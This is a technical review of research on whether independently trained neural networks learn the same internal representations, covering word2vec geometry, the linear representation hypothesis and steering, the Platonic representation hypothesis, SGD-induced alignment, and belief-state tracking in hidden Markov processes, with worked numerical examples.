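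A model with enough dimensions to reproduce every entry of the edited matrix would also reproduce the zeros. A model with fewer dimensions has to rely on the broad patterns that many words share.

This favors the idea that separately trained models converge, because a geometry that thousands of words support shouldn't depend much on which sentences are in a training set. But the experiment doesn't measure the effect of deleting whole sentences, which would also have removed some of the months' links to seasonal words.

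### Would two models get the same vectors?

Two models that match M\* perfectly have the same Gram matrix, which fixes the length of every vector and the angle between any two. Their vectors can therefore differ only by a rotation or reflection. Identical next-token predictions guarantee less, because they allow the angles to differ.

But word2vec normally keeps two vectors for each word, one for its use as the central word and one for its use as a neighbour. The data then determine the central-word vectors only up to an invertible linear map, as with the embeddings of next-token models. Karkada and colleagues recover the stronger result by assuming specially matched starting weights. As in the linear networks, the training process selects among the solutions that the data allow.

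Ties between eigenvalues add more freedom. The two waves with one cycle per year have equal eigenvalues, so nothing determines which month sits at the top of the circle. This is harmless if models keep both waves, because a rotation then maps one model's circle onto another's. It matters if a model has room for only one of the tied components. Suppose the hidden layer in the example with the canary, the salmon, the oak and the rose has only three units. One network could separate the canary from the salmon but give the oak and the rose the same vector, and another could do the reverse with the same error. No function, linear or not, would map either hidden layer to the other.

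Exact ties between eigenvalues are probably rare in real text, but near ties have a similar effect on models trained on different corpora. A small change in the statistics can mix or reorder eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are close, but it barely moves those whose eigenvalues are well separated. Two models should therefore agree most on strong, broad features and least on weak ones. Larger differences between corpora could move particular words without changing the overall shape. In Australian text, for example, "ski" would presumably move to the opposite side of the circle, near July, but the months would still form a circle in the same order.

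The theory also doesn't cover what a deep model does with these vectors. To answer "Which month is five months after November?", a model could rotate the circle by five twelfths of a turn. It could also convert November to 11, add 5 and subtract 12, or recall the answer. The pairwise statistics that produce the circle would be the same in each case. Karkada and colleagues treat the origin of the geometry and its use as two separate research programmes. One of the papers they cite on its use is by Feucht and colleagues (2026). According to its title, the language model Llama reasons about cyclic concepts with base-10 addition.

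## The linear representation hypothesis: would two models share concept directions?

The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that neural networks encode high-level concepts, such as whether a text is in French or whether a person in it is female, as directions in their activation spaces. Word2vec's parallelograms are an early example. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a weak form of the hypothesis, in which some features are approximately directions, from a strong form, in which all or nearly all are.

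Both forms describe one model at a time, so neither implies that the same concepts are linear in every model. Suppose one model has a direction for gender but not for tense, and another has a direction for tense but not for gender. The weak form is true of both, but they share neither direction. The strong form could also be true of two models that have different features, because it only requires each model to encode its own features as directions.

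The popularity of the linear representation hypothesis isn't much evidence for either claim. According to *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), a substantial share of earlier work assumes the hypothesis to justify linear methods.

### Reading a concept and changing it

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, made the hypothesis precise for a model's last layer. They define a concept as something about the output that can change while everything else stays the same. "King" and "queen" differ only in gender, as do "man" and "woman". A concept has a direction w in unembedding space if the difference between the two words in every such pair is a positive multiple of w:

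g(queen) − g(king) = α × w, with α > 0

The multiple α can vary from pair to pair. The log-ratio of two tokens' probabilities is the dot product of the embedding with their unembedding difference, so

log [p(queen | x) / p(king | x)] = α × f(x)·w

This makes w a linear probe, a set of weights that reads a concept from an activation vector. If most French text were about men, a gender probe trained on examples might partly measure whether the text is French, but w would not.

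Changing a concept requires a direction in embedding space. Park and colleagues compare pairs of contexts, such as "He is the monarch of England," and "She is the monarch of England," that differ in the target concept but not in any concept that can vary independently of it. If the embedding differences for all such pairs are positive multiples of one vector v, then v is the concept's embedding direction. Adding v to an embedding (steering) makes "queen" more likely relative to "king" without making French words more likely relative to English ones.

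The two directions can point in quite different ways. Suppose a model of width 2 has these unembeddings:

| | Male | Female |
|---|---|---|
| English | king (0, 0) | queen (1, 0) |
| French | roi (1, 1) | reine (2, 1) |

The gender direction w is (1, 0), and the direction from English to French is (1, 1). Adding (1, 0) to an embedding raises the logits of both "queen" and "roi" by 1 relative to "king". Adding (1, −1) raises "queen" by 1 and leaves "roi" unchanged. The best vector for steering gender is therefore 45 degrees from the one used to measure it.

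### The causal inner product

An inner product, such as the ordinary dot product, is a rule for multiplying two vectors that defines lengths and angles. Park and colleagues look for an inner product under which two concepts are perpendicular whenever they are causally separable, meaning that each can change without the other. Gender and the choice between English and French are causally separable, as the four words in the table show. English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not, because an English word can't be changed into both French and Russian at once.

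To derive a formula, they assume that if someone picks a word at random from the vocabulary, its value for one concept is no guide to its value for a causally separable one. The derivation still leaves one free number per dimension. With the simplest choice, the causal inner product is

⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀ Cov(g)⁻¹ b

where Cov(g) is the covariance matrix of the unembeddings. In the example, Cov(g) has rows (0.5, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.25), and its inverse has rows (4, −4) and (−4, 8). The inner product of the two concept directions is then 0. Multiplying the gender direction (1, 0) by the inverse gives (4, −4), which is the steering direction. The formula therefore converts a direction for reading a concept into one for changing it.

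This inner product also matters for comparing models. Identical predictions determine unembedding differences only up to an invertible matrix A, which can change ordinary angles. But A also changes the covariance matrix from Cov(g) to A Cov(g) Aᵀ, and the two changes cancel in the inner product. Linearly equivalent models therefore have the same angles between concepts under this inner product, even when their ordinary cosine similarities differ.

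Park and colleagues tested these ideas on LLaMA-2 with 7 billion parameters, using 27 concepts, such as verb tenses, plurals and pairs of languages. For every concept except the relation between a thing and its parts, the differences between paired words aligned with the concept's direction much better than differences between random words did. Most pairs of concepts were nearly perpendicular under the causal inner product. Steering also worked as predicted. After "Long live the", the most likely next word was "king", but adding enough of the gender vector made it "queen" and pushed "king" out of the top five.

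The perpendicular directions are the weakest part of this evidence. Golechha and colleagues (2025) argue in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that the same pattern appears practically everywhere, even where it shouldn't. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the width of this model, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity within about 0.016 of zero. Dividing out the covariance also tends to make vectors perpendicular. The alignment of word pairs and the steering results don't depend on this pattern, but they come from the last layer of one model.

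### Why training might produce directions

*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) offers two explanations of why a model would encode concepts as directions. In its simplified account of language, a list of yes-or-no concepts specifies the next word, and each combination of yeses and noes has its own word. A context determines some of these concepts and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" determines royalty but not gender, so the next word could be "king" or "queen".

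The first explanation covers contexts that leave a concept open. Suppose that in all of them, a model gives "queen" the same odds against "king", and "woman" those same odds against "man". Then for every such context

f(x)·[g(queen) − g(king)] = f(x)·[g(woman) − g(man)] = constant

The two unembedding differences have the same dot product with each of these embeddings, so they can differ only by a component perpendicular to all the embeddings. Once that component is removed, the two differences are parallel.

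Matching odds are a strong assumption, because "The nurse is a" and "The plumber is a" both leave gender open, but presumably with different odds. The odds would match if concepts were independent, which is similar to what Korchinski and colleagues assumed for word2vec. The theorem also requires the odds to match for words that the context rules out, such as "man" and "woman" when the next word has to be royal. Both words then have a true probability of zero, so the data don't determine their ratio.

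The second explanation concerns contexts that settle a concept. If a context makes it certain that the person is female, "king" should have a probability of zero. The softmax can only approach zero, by making the gap between the logits of "queen" and "king" larger and larger. Jiang and colleagues isolate this part of training. Let f₁ be the embedding of a context that settles only that the person is female, and f₀ that of a context that settles only that the person is male. For each pair of words with unembedding difference Δ, the loss is

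exp(−Δ·f₁) + exp(Δ·f₀)

The theorem assumes that the embeddings stay fixed and only the unembeddings are trained, by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes them in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. Each step adds a multiple of f₁ to Δ and subtracts a multiple of f₀. As Δ grows without limit, its starting value matters less, and its direction approaches the one that separates f₁ from f₀ by the widest margin. That direction depends only on the two embeddings, so it is the same for every pair of words that differ in gender. For example, if f₁ is (1, 0) and f₀ is (0, 1), Δ approaches the direction (1, −1) for every such pair.

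A further theorem covers the case where the embeddings are trained too. It assumes that f₁, f₀ and all the differences start out perpendicular and equally long, as random vectors in a high-dimensional space roughly are. The differences then align with one another and with f₁ − f₀, so the direction for reading the concept becomes the same as the direction for changing it. Both theorems assume a simplified loss and training on only one concept, and the alignment is complete only in the limit of infinite training. They also treat the embeddings as free vectors rather than as outputs of a network whose weights are shared across many contexts.

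Simulations suggest the effect is more general. Jiang and colleagues generated data from three to seven concepts with random dependencies between them, so that the odds didn't have to match, and trained on all the concepts together. The average cosine similarity between the differences for one concept was at least 0.97 in both spaces. In LLaMA-2, the embedding and unembedding directions for related concepts were better aligned than those for unrelated ones, although the similarities were much lower than in the simulations.

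This work gives a reason to expect concept directions in each model, but it doesn't relate one model's directions to another's. The widest-margin direction depends on the embeddings, which differ between models. The theorems don't address whether one linear map could match the two models' directions for many concepts at once.

### All models or none

Marconato and colleagues make that connection for models with identical predictions, asking whether a linear property of one such model must also hold in the others. Their main example is relational linearity, which concerns what happens when a question follows a text.

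Let s be a text and q a question, and let sq be the text followed by the question. A model represents q linearly if a fixed matrix A_q and a fixed vector a_q satisfy

f(sq) = A_q f(s) + a_q

for every text s. The equation doesn't have to hold in full, only in the part of the space that matters for the answers under consideration, which Marconato and colleagues call Γ.

For the question "Is the text written in English?", the relevant answers are "yes" and "no", and Γ is the line along u = g(yes) − g(no). The log-odds of "yes" after the question are f(sq)·u. Substituting the equation above gives

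log-odds of "yes" = f(s)·(A_qᵀu) + a_q·u

The right side is a linear probe with weights A_qᵀu, applied to the embedding of the text without the question. If the model answers correctly, a flat boundary separates English texts from other texts in its embedding space.

Now take a second model with the same predictions. It gives the same answers, and its embeddings f′ are related to the first model's by f = A f′. The weights w in the first model therefore correspond to Aᵀw in the second. Suppose A has rows (2, 0) and (1, 1), the probe's weights in the first model are (0, 1), and the constant a_q·u is zero:

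| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| "All roads lead to Rome" | (1, 2) | (0.5, 1.5) |
| "Tutte le strade portano a Roma" | (2, −1) | (1, −2) |
| Weights of the probe | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Log-odds of "yes" for the English text | 2 | 2 |
| Log-odds of "yes" for the Italian text | −1 | −1 |

The probes point in different directions but give identical readings. Conversely, if no linear rule in the first model takes the embeddings of texts to the relevant part of the embeddings after the question, none exists in the second, because an invertible linear map can't make a nonlinear relationship linear. So the property holds either in all models with the same predictions or in none of them.

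When the diversity condition fails, the theorem needs two further assumptions. The answers must depend only on the part of the unembedding space that affects predictions, and the probe must read only the part of the embedding that affects them. Suppose the first model stores the language of a text in a coordinate that doesn't affect its prediction of the word right after the text. A second model could fill this coordinate with noise and still predict the same next words. If it also gave the right answer once the question was in the context, the two models would make identical predictions, but the probe would work only in the first.

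Within the part of the space that affects predictions, the unembedding difference between "easy" and "easiest" is parallel to the one between "lucky" and "luckiest" exactly when the log probability ratios of the two pairs are proportional across all contexts. This condition involves only probabilities, so it also holds in all such models or in none. Outside that part of the space, the vectors can differ. If a model's embeddings vary only along the first axis, then unembedding differences of (1, 0) and (2, 0) give the same predictions as (1, 5) and (2, −3). The first two are parallel, but the other two are 135 degrees apart.

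Researchers nevertheless observe parallel pairs in the full space, and Jiang and colleagues' second theorem may explain why. In their setting, gradient descent never changes the component of Δ that is perpendicular to the embeddings. The rest of Δ keeps growing, so the perpendicular component becomes relatively small.

The all-or-none theorem is the clearest argument that two models would share concept directions, but it requires their predictions to be identical. Similar predictions may not be enough, since the distilled bird classifiers matched their teachers' accuracy but lost most of the attributes the teachers had encoded linearly. Like linear identifiability, the theorem holds regardless of how a model computes its last layer.

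### Circles, superposition and feature dictionaries

Some features can't be encoded by a single direction. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels et al., 2025) found that language models represent days and months in circles, which need two dimensions, and compute with these representations.

Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, reply that a linear feature can have more than one dimension. If two linearly equivalent models each represent the months as a circle, that circle lies in a plane, and the invertible linear map between the models takes one plane to the other. The map may turn the circle into an ellipse, so the distances between months need not match. Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, extend the original definition to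 concepts with no natural opposite, such as whether the output is about an animal.

Superposition causes a different problem. No inner product allows more than d mutually perpendicular directions in d dimensions. A model with more causally separable concepts than dimensions therefore can't have an exact causal inner product, and steering one concept may unavoidably affect others, though the side effects can be small if the directions are nearly perpendicular. Superposition doesn't in itself prevent two models from matching. If an activation is a weighted sum of feature directions, a linear map transforms each direction and keeps the weights.

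More than one set of feature directions can fit the same activations. Suppose a layer produces the vectors (1, 0) for red things, (0, 1) for square things and (1, 1) for red squares. One dictionary of features contains "red" and "square", and represents a red square as their sum. Another adds a separate "red square" feature with direction (1, 1). Both reproduce every activation exactly. Preferring descriptions that use few features at a time narrows the choice, but Yao and colleagues note that it generally doesn't remove the ambiguity.

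Researchers find these dictionaries with sparse autoencoders, which are networks that learn to reconstruct another network's activations through a wide hidden layer in which only a few units are active at once. Each hidden unit has a direction in the original activation space, which researchers treat as a candidate feature.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained sparse autoencoders on the same activations with different seeds. Two autoencoders with about 131,000 hidden units each, trained on one layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features. They found this kind of mismatch in three language models, though its severity depended on the type of autoencoder.

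This experiment compared two autoencoders trained on the same activations from one model, so the disagreement came entirely from the autoencoders. That doesn't show that independently trained language models have different features, but it does make their features harder to compare. If autoencoders trained on two different models shared 30% of their features, this would be no worse than the agreement between autoencoders trained on one model.

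### Moving directions between models

A more direct test is to map a concept's direction from one model into another and see whether it still works. The right map depends on whether the direction is a steering vector or a probe. Yao and colleagues point out that if a matrix A converts one model's activations into another's, a steering vector v becomes Av, but a probe w becomes A⁻ᵀw, where A⁻ᵀ is the inverse transpose of A. The two maps give the same direction for every vector only if A is a rotation or reflection, with or without uniform scaling.

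Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, applied both rules to models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They fitted linear maps between the models' middle layers on neutral text, then transferred directions for truthfulness and sentiment. The transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the target model's own above-chance performance. For steering, they used the mean difference, the average activation for one class of texts minus the average for the other. In 11 of 12 comparisons, it kept less of its effect than the probe did. However, nine of the 12 comparisons were inconclusive by the criteria Sadeghi and Becker had set in advance.

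Within each model, the best direction for reading truthfulness or sentiment also differed from the best direction for steering it. A probe can use anything that correlates with a concept, including information that later layers don't use. So a probe that transfers well is evidence that both models contain the information in a linear form, but not that they use it in the same way.

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) compared directions by their effect on the output. For each word, they calculated the direction at an earlier layer that most increases a model's tendency to produce that word. They did this by multiplying the word's unembedding by Jᵀ, where J is a linear approximation of the later layers, averaged over many contexts.

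They first compared the similarities between these word directions across 23 language models from five families. On a scale where 1 means the patterns of similarity are proportional and 0 means they are unrelated, models from different families scored 0.78 in late layers. The unembeddings alone scored 0.64, so similar output vectors don't fully explain the agreement.

Murphy and Brostow then fitted a rotation between pairs of models on 6,000 words and used it to transfer the directions for 300 others. The rotation achieved 92% of the steering effect of the best linear map they could fit. This is closer agreement than the identifiability theorems predict, since those allow any invertible linear map. It is also more direct evidence about computation than a match between activations, because it depends on what the later layers do with a direction. But J summarises those layers in a single average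 matrix, and different sequences of steps can have the same average effect. The test also covers only directions for individual words, which may transfer more easily than those for abstract concepts such as truthfulness.

A vector can steer a second model even without closely matching that model's own direction. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) describes transferring emotion vectors between models that process both images and text. In four pairings involving Ministral-3, the text-derived vectors had a cosine similarity of only 0.18 to 0.29 with the target model's own vectors after mapping, but they still steered it towards the intended emotions. A unit vector with a cosine similarity of 0.2 has a component of 0.2 along the target direction, which may be enough to shift the output if the steering is strong and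 the rest of the vector has little effect.

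## The Platonic representation hypothesis: pressure from tasks, capacity and training

The arguments so far mostly compare models that make the same predictions or learn from the same text. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argued more broadly in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks trained on different data, for different purposes and even on different kinds of input are converging on one representation. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners know objects only by the shadows they cast on a wall. Photographs and captions correspond to the shadows, and the shared representation would be a statistical model of the world they record.

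Huh and colleagues describe each model by its kernel, the table of dot products between its vectors for every pair of inputs. To compare two models, they list each input's k nearest neighbours in both and average the share that appears in both lists. Among 78 vision models, those that solved more tasks shared more neighbours with one another. Huh and colleagues also gave photographs from Wikipedia to vision models and the matching captions to language models. Language models that predicted text better agreed more closely with the vision models. The score reached only 0.16 out of 1, and the paper leaves open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

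### Three arguments for convergence

Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect convergence. All three are plausibility arguments, and they label them hypotheses.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" first argues from the number of tasks. A representation that is good enough for ten tasks is also good enough for any five of them, so adding tasks can shrink the set of adequate representations but never enlarge it. This is a good reason to expect different networks to keep some of the same information, since a network that must do more can discard less. But the remaining representations needn't resemble one another, because a network can still multiply a layer by an invertible matrix and undo this in the next, however many tasks it performs. Requiring good performance on new data doesn't remove this freedom either. In the two-layer linear networks that Braun and colleagues studied,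 solutions that ignore input directions missing from the training data allow exactly the same range of hidden vectors for the training inputs as solutions that respond to those directions arbitrarily.

According to the capacity argument, two small models may be unable to express the best representation and so learn different approximations of it, while two large models can both learn it. This assumes that there is a single best representation, that training finds it, and that different training objectives have similar optima. However, larger models can also express more alternatives to that representation. Huh and colleagues raise this problem, asking what would stop a model with a billion parameters from learning its own needlessly complicated representation.

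Their answer is that networks are biased towards simple solutions, and that this bias is stronger in larger networks. Some of it comes from weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and some appears without any explicit penalty. But a simple function can have many representations, as the two XOR networks show, and a bias towards simple functions doesn't favour one representation over another. A bias towards small weights can constrain the representation further. In Braun and colleagues' networks, it determines the hidden vectors up to a rotation or reflection. The argument therefore depends on what kind of simplicity training favours.

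### The kernel that contrastive learners share

Huh and colleagues also derive what the common representation would be in an idealised world:

1. The world is a sequence of discrete events. Each event has exactly one photograph and one caption, and no two events share either.
2. A contrastive learner receives pairs of observations and learns to distinguish those that occurred close together in time from those drawn at random. The best possible judgement depends on the pair's pointwise mutual information (PMI), the measure that word2vec's dot products approximate.
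3. The learner scores a pair by the dot product of its two vectors. At the optimum, f(a)·f(b) = PMI(a, b) + c, where c is the same for every pair.
4. Because events, photographs and captions correspond one to one, two photographs occur together exactly as often as their captions do. The PMI tables for images and text are therefore identical.

The squared distance between two vectors is f(a)·f(a) + f(b)·f(b) − 2f(a)·f(b), so the constant c cancels. Every distance would be the same in an image model and a text model, so a rigid motion would map one model's vectors onto the other's.

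The derivation requires, among other demanding conditions, that captions correspond one to one with images. Real captions don't, because one such as "A dog on a beach" describes thousands of photographs. Huh and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that the amount of information two inputs share limits how well their representations can match. To support this, they used a language model to shorten detailed captions and found that representations of the longer captions aligned better with those of the vision models. They also built a representation of colours from how often colours appear together in photographs. Its layout of colours roughly matched both the layout in language models and human judgements of which colours are similar.

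Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, raise further objections. Images and text may have different PMI tables. Representations have at most a few thousand dimensions, so their dot products can match a PMI table for billions of items only if that table has low rank, at least approximately. The table must also have no negative eigenvalues, apart from the effect of the constant. Bangachev and colleagues know of no evidence for the low rank and call the eigenvalue condition unjustified. The closely related co-occurrence matrix that Karkada and colleagues built from Wikipedia doesn't meet the eigenvalue condition. Finally, the derivation covers only contrastive learners, not models that predict the next token.

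### How stochastic gradient descent can select one solution

Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, prove that two networks can converge even when the loss doesn't require it. They study an embedded deep linear network:

f(x) = M_O W_D … W₁ M_I x

Training adjusts the D matrices W. The invertible matrices M_I and M_O stay fixed and represent the rest of a larger network, so they can differ between the two networks. The networks may also see different views of the data. If the underlying input is x, network A receives Z_A x and network B receives Z_B x, for any invertible matrices Z_A and Z_B. The target output is Vx + ε, where V is a fixed matrix and ε is noise unrelated to x.

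Two layers are perfectly aligned if the dot product of the vectors for each pair of inputs is the same in both layers, up to one common factor. A rotation or reflection and a change of scale then turn one layer's vectors into the other's. Almost none of the solutions that minimise the loss are aligned in this way, because the same freedom to insert an invertible matrix between layers destroys the alignment unless the matrix only rotates or reflects and scales uniformly.

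Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) chooses among these solutions because it updates the weights using only one or a few examples at a time. At the minimum, the gradient averages zero over all examples, but the noise in the targets means that each example still pulls the weights in some direction. Earlier work showed that, to a first approximation, the result is the same as minimising

average loss + η × average of ‖gradient for one example‖²

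where η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the steps. Among solutions with equal loss, SGD should therefore favour those where individual examples pull least.

A network with two trained layers and no fixed matrices shows why this produces alignment. Its hidden vector is h = W₁Zx. If the noise is equally strong in every direction, the extra term is proportional to

a × ‖W₂‖² + b × average of ‖h‖²

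where a depends on the average length of the inputs and b on the noise. The network must also keep its outputs right, so W₂h = Vx. The matrix Z affects these two conditions only through the number a, and changing a only rescales h. Networks that see different views therefore learn the same hidden vectors, up to scale and rotation. Braun and colleagues had found that minimising the size of the hidden vectors and output weights makes the hidden vectors unique up to a rotation or reflection. This is the same calculation, except that SGD supplies the pressure.

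Suppose x₁ and x₂ are independent with a variance of 1, and the targets are 4x₁ and x₂, plus noise with a variance of 1. Network B receives the second input magnified four times. Up to a rotation or reflection, the solutions are:

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Input received | (x₁, x₂) | (x₁, 4x₂) |
| First-layer weights favoured by SGD | 2 and 1 | 3.4 and 0.43 |
| Resulting hidden vector | (2x₁, x₂) | 1.7 × (2x₁, x₂) |
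| Hidden vector with weight decay instead | (2x₁, x₂) | (2x₁, 2x₂) |

The full theorem allows any depth and any width at least as large as the rank of V. It matches every hidden layer with every other, both within each network and across the two. This is possible because the middle layers only rotate the vectors, while the first and last layers perform most of the transformation. Bangachev and colleagues object that such a network is equivalent to one with a single layer, so the theorem can't capture what depth contributes in practical models.

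None of the three 2024 arguments explains this convergence. All the competing solutions compute the same function, so they perform the same tasks and are equally simple as functions, and the result doesn't require a large network. The proof describes the minima of a loss that approximates SGD in the limit of a small learning rate, but it doesn't show that SGD reaches them.

### What breaks the alignment

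Ziyin and Chuang list six ways to break the alignment:

- Weight decay penalises the first-layer weights themselves, which have to compensate for Z. The hidden vectors then depend on the view of the data, as in the last row of the table.
- With infinitely small steps (gradient flow), examples no longer jostle the weights. The difference W₂ᵀW₂ − W₁W₁ᵀ then stays constant throughout training, so the final representation depends on the starting weights.
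- Transforming the targets changes the hidden vectors, although transforming the inputs does not. Ziyin and Chuang note that experiments have yet to confirm this prediction.
- Training may stall at a saddle point, where the network has learned only part of the task.
- One network may receive relevant information that the other lacks.
- The aligned solution may lie where the loss curves so steeply that SGD can't settle there. Strongly stretched inputs can cause this.

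The problem with weight decay is awkward for the hypothesis, because Huh and colleagues count weight decay among the pressures towards convergence. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, help reconcile the two positions. In the linear autoencoders they studied, two runs on the same data reach the same kernel if they use weight decay. Under gradient flow without it, runs with independent starting weights almost always reach different kernels, however much data they have. Weight decay can therefore align networks trained on the same data in the same form and misalign networks trained on different versions of it, which is closer to the case of images and captions.

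The proof also requires the errors that remain after training to be unrelated to the input. If some inputs are harder than others, as they usually are, the best solution may no longer be aligned.

### New measurements of the original evidence

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, tested whether larger models get higher similarity scores partly by chance. They examined centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares two whole kernels and equals 1 if they are proportional after centring. For unrelated vectors, CKA grows with the ratio of dimensions to inputs, so wider models score higher. Researchers also often report only the best match over all pairs of layers, which gives deeper models more chances of a high score.

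To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairing of images and captions many times and found the best-matching layers again after each shuffle. They took the score that only about 5% of shuffles exceeded as a threshold, then rescaled the scores so that this threshold became 0 and perfect agreement stayed at 1. If the threshold is 0.4, a raw score of 0.5 becomes (0.5 − 0.4) / (1 − 0.4), or about 0.17.

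They applied this to 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model, using 1,024 images with captions. For each measure, they calculated how strongly the score correlated with the language model's ability:

| Measure | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance (error after the best rotation) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Overlap of the 10 nearest neighbours | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

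Neighbour overlap hardly changes because its chance level doesn't depend on width. With 10 neighbours and 1,024 inputs, the chance level is 10/1,023, or about 0.01. Huh and colleagues' score of 0.16 is far above this, but the models still share fewer than two neighbours in ten.

After the correction, the models didn't agree on distances even among close neighbours. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models converge on which inputs are near each other but not on the overall geometry. They found the same pattern with video models that were large enough, and say that their result refines the Platonic hypothesis rather than refuting it. In 2024, Huh and colleagues had also reported only a very weak trend with CKA. They defended neighbour overlap by arguing that the exact similarity of unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter.

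Shi and colleagues offer a stronger defence, arguing that the correction itself can remove a real trend. Suppose a small model has a best match of 0.4 and a large one 0.5, and shuffling gives chance scores of 0.2 and 0.4. The corrected scores are 0.25 and 0.17, so the trend reverses. But the large model's high chance score may come from a layer whose activations vary in many directions, rather than from the layer that matched best. In the LLaMA-1 family, the correction changed a trend of 0.68 to −0.85. When Shi and colleagues instead compared fixed layers, in the middle or at the end of the language models, the trend in corrected CKA kept its original sign. Whether the whole geometry converges is therefore still an open question.

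According to Shi and colleagues, *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) found that neighbour overlap collapses on larger sets of images and captions unless the number of neighbours grows too. They attribute at least part of this to scale, since ten neighbours are the closest 1% of 1,024 inputs but the closest 0.001% of a million, which is a much finer comparison. When the number of neighbours is a fixed percentage of the inputs, the overlap stays roughly stable. Two models may therefore both place pictures of dogs near each other but differ in which dog pictures they place closest together.

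### Why neighbours might match when distances don't

Different training objectives can produce the Aristotelian pattern. Shi and colleagues analysed two contrastive learners that see the same data but minimise different losses. If the squared distance between two inputs is D in one model, it approaches 2(1 − e^(−D/2t)) in the other, given enough data and some conditions on its distribution. Here t is a constant called the temperature. With t = 0.5, squared distances of 0.5, 1 and 2 become 0.79, 1.26 and 1.73. The distances keep the same order, so both models have the same neighbours, but their CKA stays below 1. This result also narrows Huh and colleagues' derivation, because contrastive learners share a kernel only if their objectives have the same optimum.

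Bangachev and colleagues propose an explanation based on the linear representation hypothesis. In their account, every input has a short list of attributes, such as "dog" or "outdoors", and the list is the same for every model. A model represents the input as a weighted sum of its own directions for those attributes, plus noise. If two photographs share 20 of their 32 attributes, and the weights are equal, the dot product of their unit-length vectors will be about 20/32, or 0.63, in any good model. If they share none, the dot product comes only from noise and small overlaps between directions, which differ from model to model. Models should therefore agree on how similar close pairs are, but not on the similarity of other pairs.

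To test this, they trained sparse autoencoders on 30 representations from language, text-embedding, image and image–text models. They compared the neighbours of photographs and captions from the COCO dataset, using either the original vectors or the sparse features. The neighbours usually agreed more between models when the sparse features were used, especially between images and text. Most of the exceptions were pairs of models for the same kind of input.

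They also matched the sparse features of different models one to one. The correlation was thousands of standard deviations above that for shuffled inputs. This rules out chance but doesn't show that the match is close. Even two sparse autoencoders trained on the same model can learn substantially different features.

The evidence for noise is more direct. Bangachev and colleagues compared language models with text-embedding models on common English words, in groups of 500 ordered by frequency. Agreement was higher for frequent words, and the drop for rarer words was roughly proportional to 1/√frequency, which is how the error in a statistical estimate normally grows as data become scarce. The trend persisted when they used only words that were a single token in every model, or only one part of speech. This suggests that more data would reduce some of the remaining disagreement. The largest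 models had four billion parameters, so the experiments don't show whether the trend continues in much larger models.

### Similar distances, different computations

All of these measures compare the vectors that two networks produce, not the steps that produce them. In the linear example, SGD gives both networks the same hidden vectors up to scale, but the first-layer weights are 2 and 1 in one network and 3.4 and 0.43 in the other, because each has to undo a different view of the data. Likewise, a vision model starts from pixels and a language model from tokens, so their early circuits can't be the same even if their representations end up with identical neighbours.

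Reporting the best match over all pairs of layers also hides the order of the steps. An early layer of one model may match a late layer of another, which would reveal little about whether the two models compute the same intermediate quantities.

Model stitching comes closer to testing computation. Researchers connect the first layers of one network to the last layers of another through a simple trained map and check whether the combination still performs well. Huh and colleagues cite a 2015 experiment in which Lenc and Vedaldi stitched together image classifiers trained on different datasets and found that early layers were more interchangeable than later ones. A working stitch shows that one network's later layers can use the information from the other's earlier layers, but not that the two networks' earlier layers compute that information in the same way.

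## Belief states: what any good predictor of a hidden process must track

Computational mechanics, a theory of prediction that grew out of the study of chaotic systems, describes what an ideal predictor must track as it reads a sequence. It makes more specific predictions than the Platonic representation hypothesis. For data from a known process, computational mechanics predicts the shape a network's representations should have and how they should change with each new symbol.

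### A dealer with two coins

A hidden Markov process moves at random among hidden states and emits a visible symbol at each step. The chances of each move and each symbol depend only on the current hidden state. For example, suppose a dealer repeatedly flips one of two coins. Coin A lands heads 80% of the time, and coin B 20%. After each flip, the dealer secretly switches to the other coin with 10% probability. An observer sees the result of each flip but not which coin was used.

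The observer's belief state is the probability of each hidden state, given everything seen so far. Before any flips, the probability that the dealer is using A is 0.5. Heads is four times as likely from A as from B, so after one head the probability that the dealer flipped A is 0.8. The dealer may then swap coins, so the probability that the next flip uses A is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. The probability that the next flip is heads is 0.74 × 0.8 + 0.26 × 0.2, or about 0.64.

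A single formula covers both steps. Let η be the list of the observer's probabilities, and let T⁽ˣ⁾ be a table of the chances of emitting symbol x while moving from one state to another. The new belief is

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (the sum of the entries of ηT⁽ˣ⁾)

For heads, ηT⁽ˣ⁾ is (0.37, 0.13), and dividing by the sum of 0.5 gives (0.74, 0.26). Repeating the update gives:

| Flips so far | Probability of coin A | Chance of heads next |
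|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 50% |
| Heads | 0.74 | 64% |
| Heads, heads | 0.84 | 70% |
| Heads, tails | 0.43 | 46% |
| Tails, heads | 0.57 | 54% |

### Why the next symbol isn't enough

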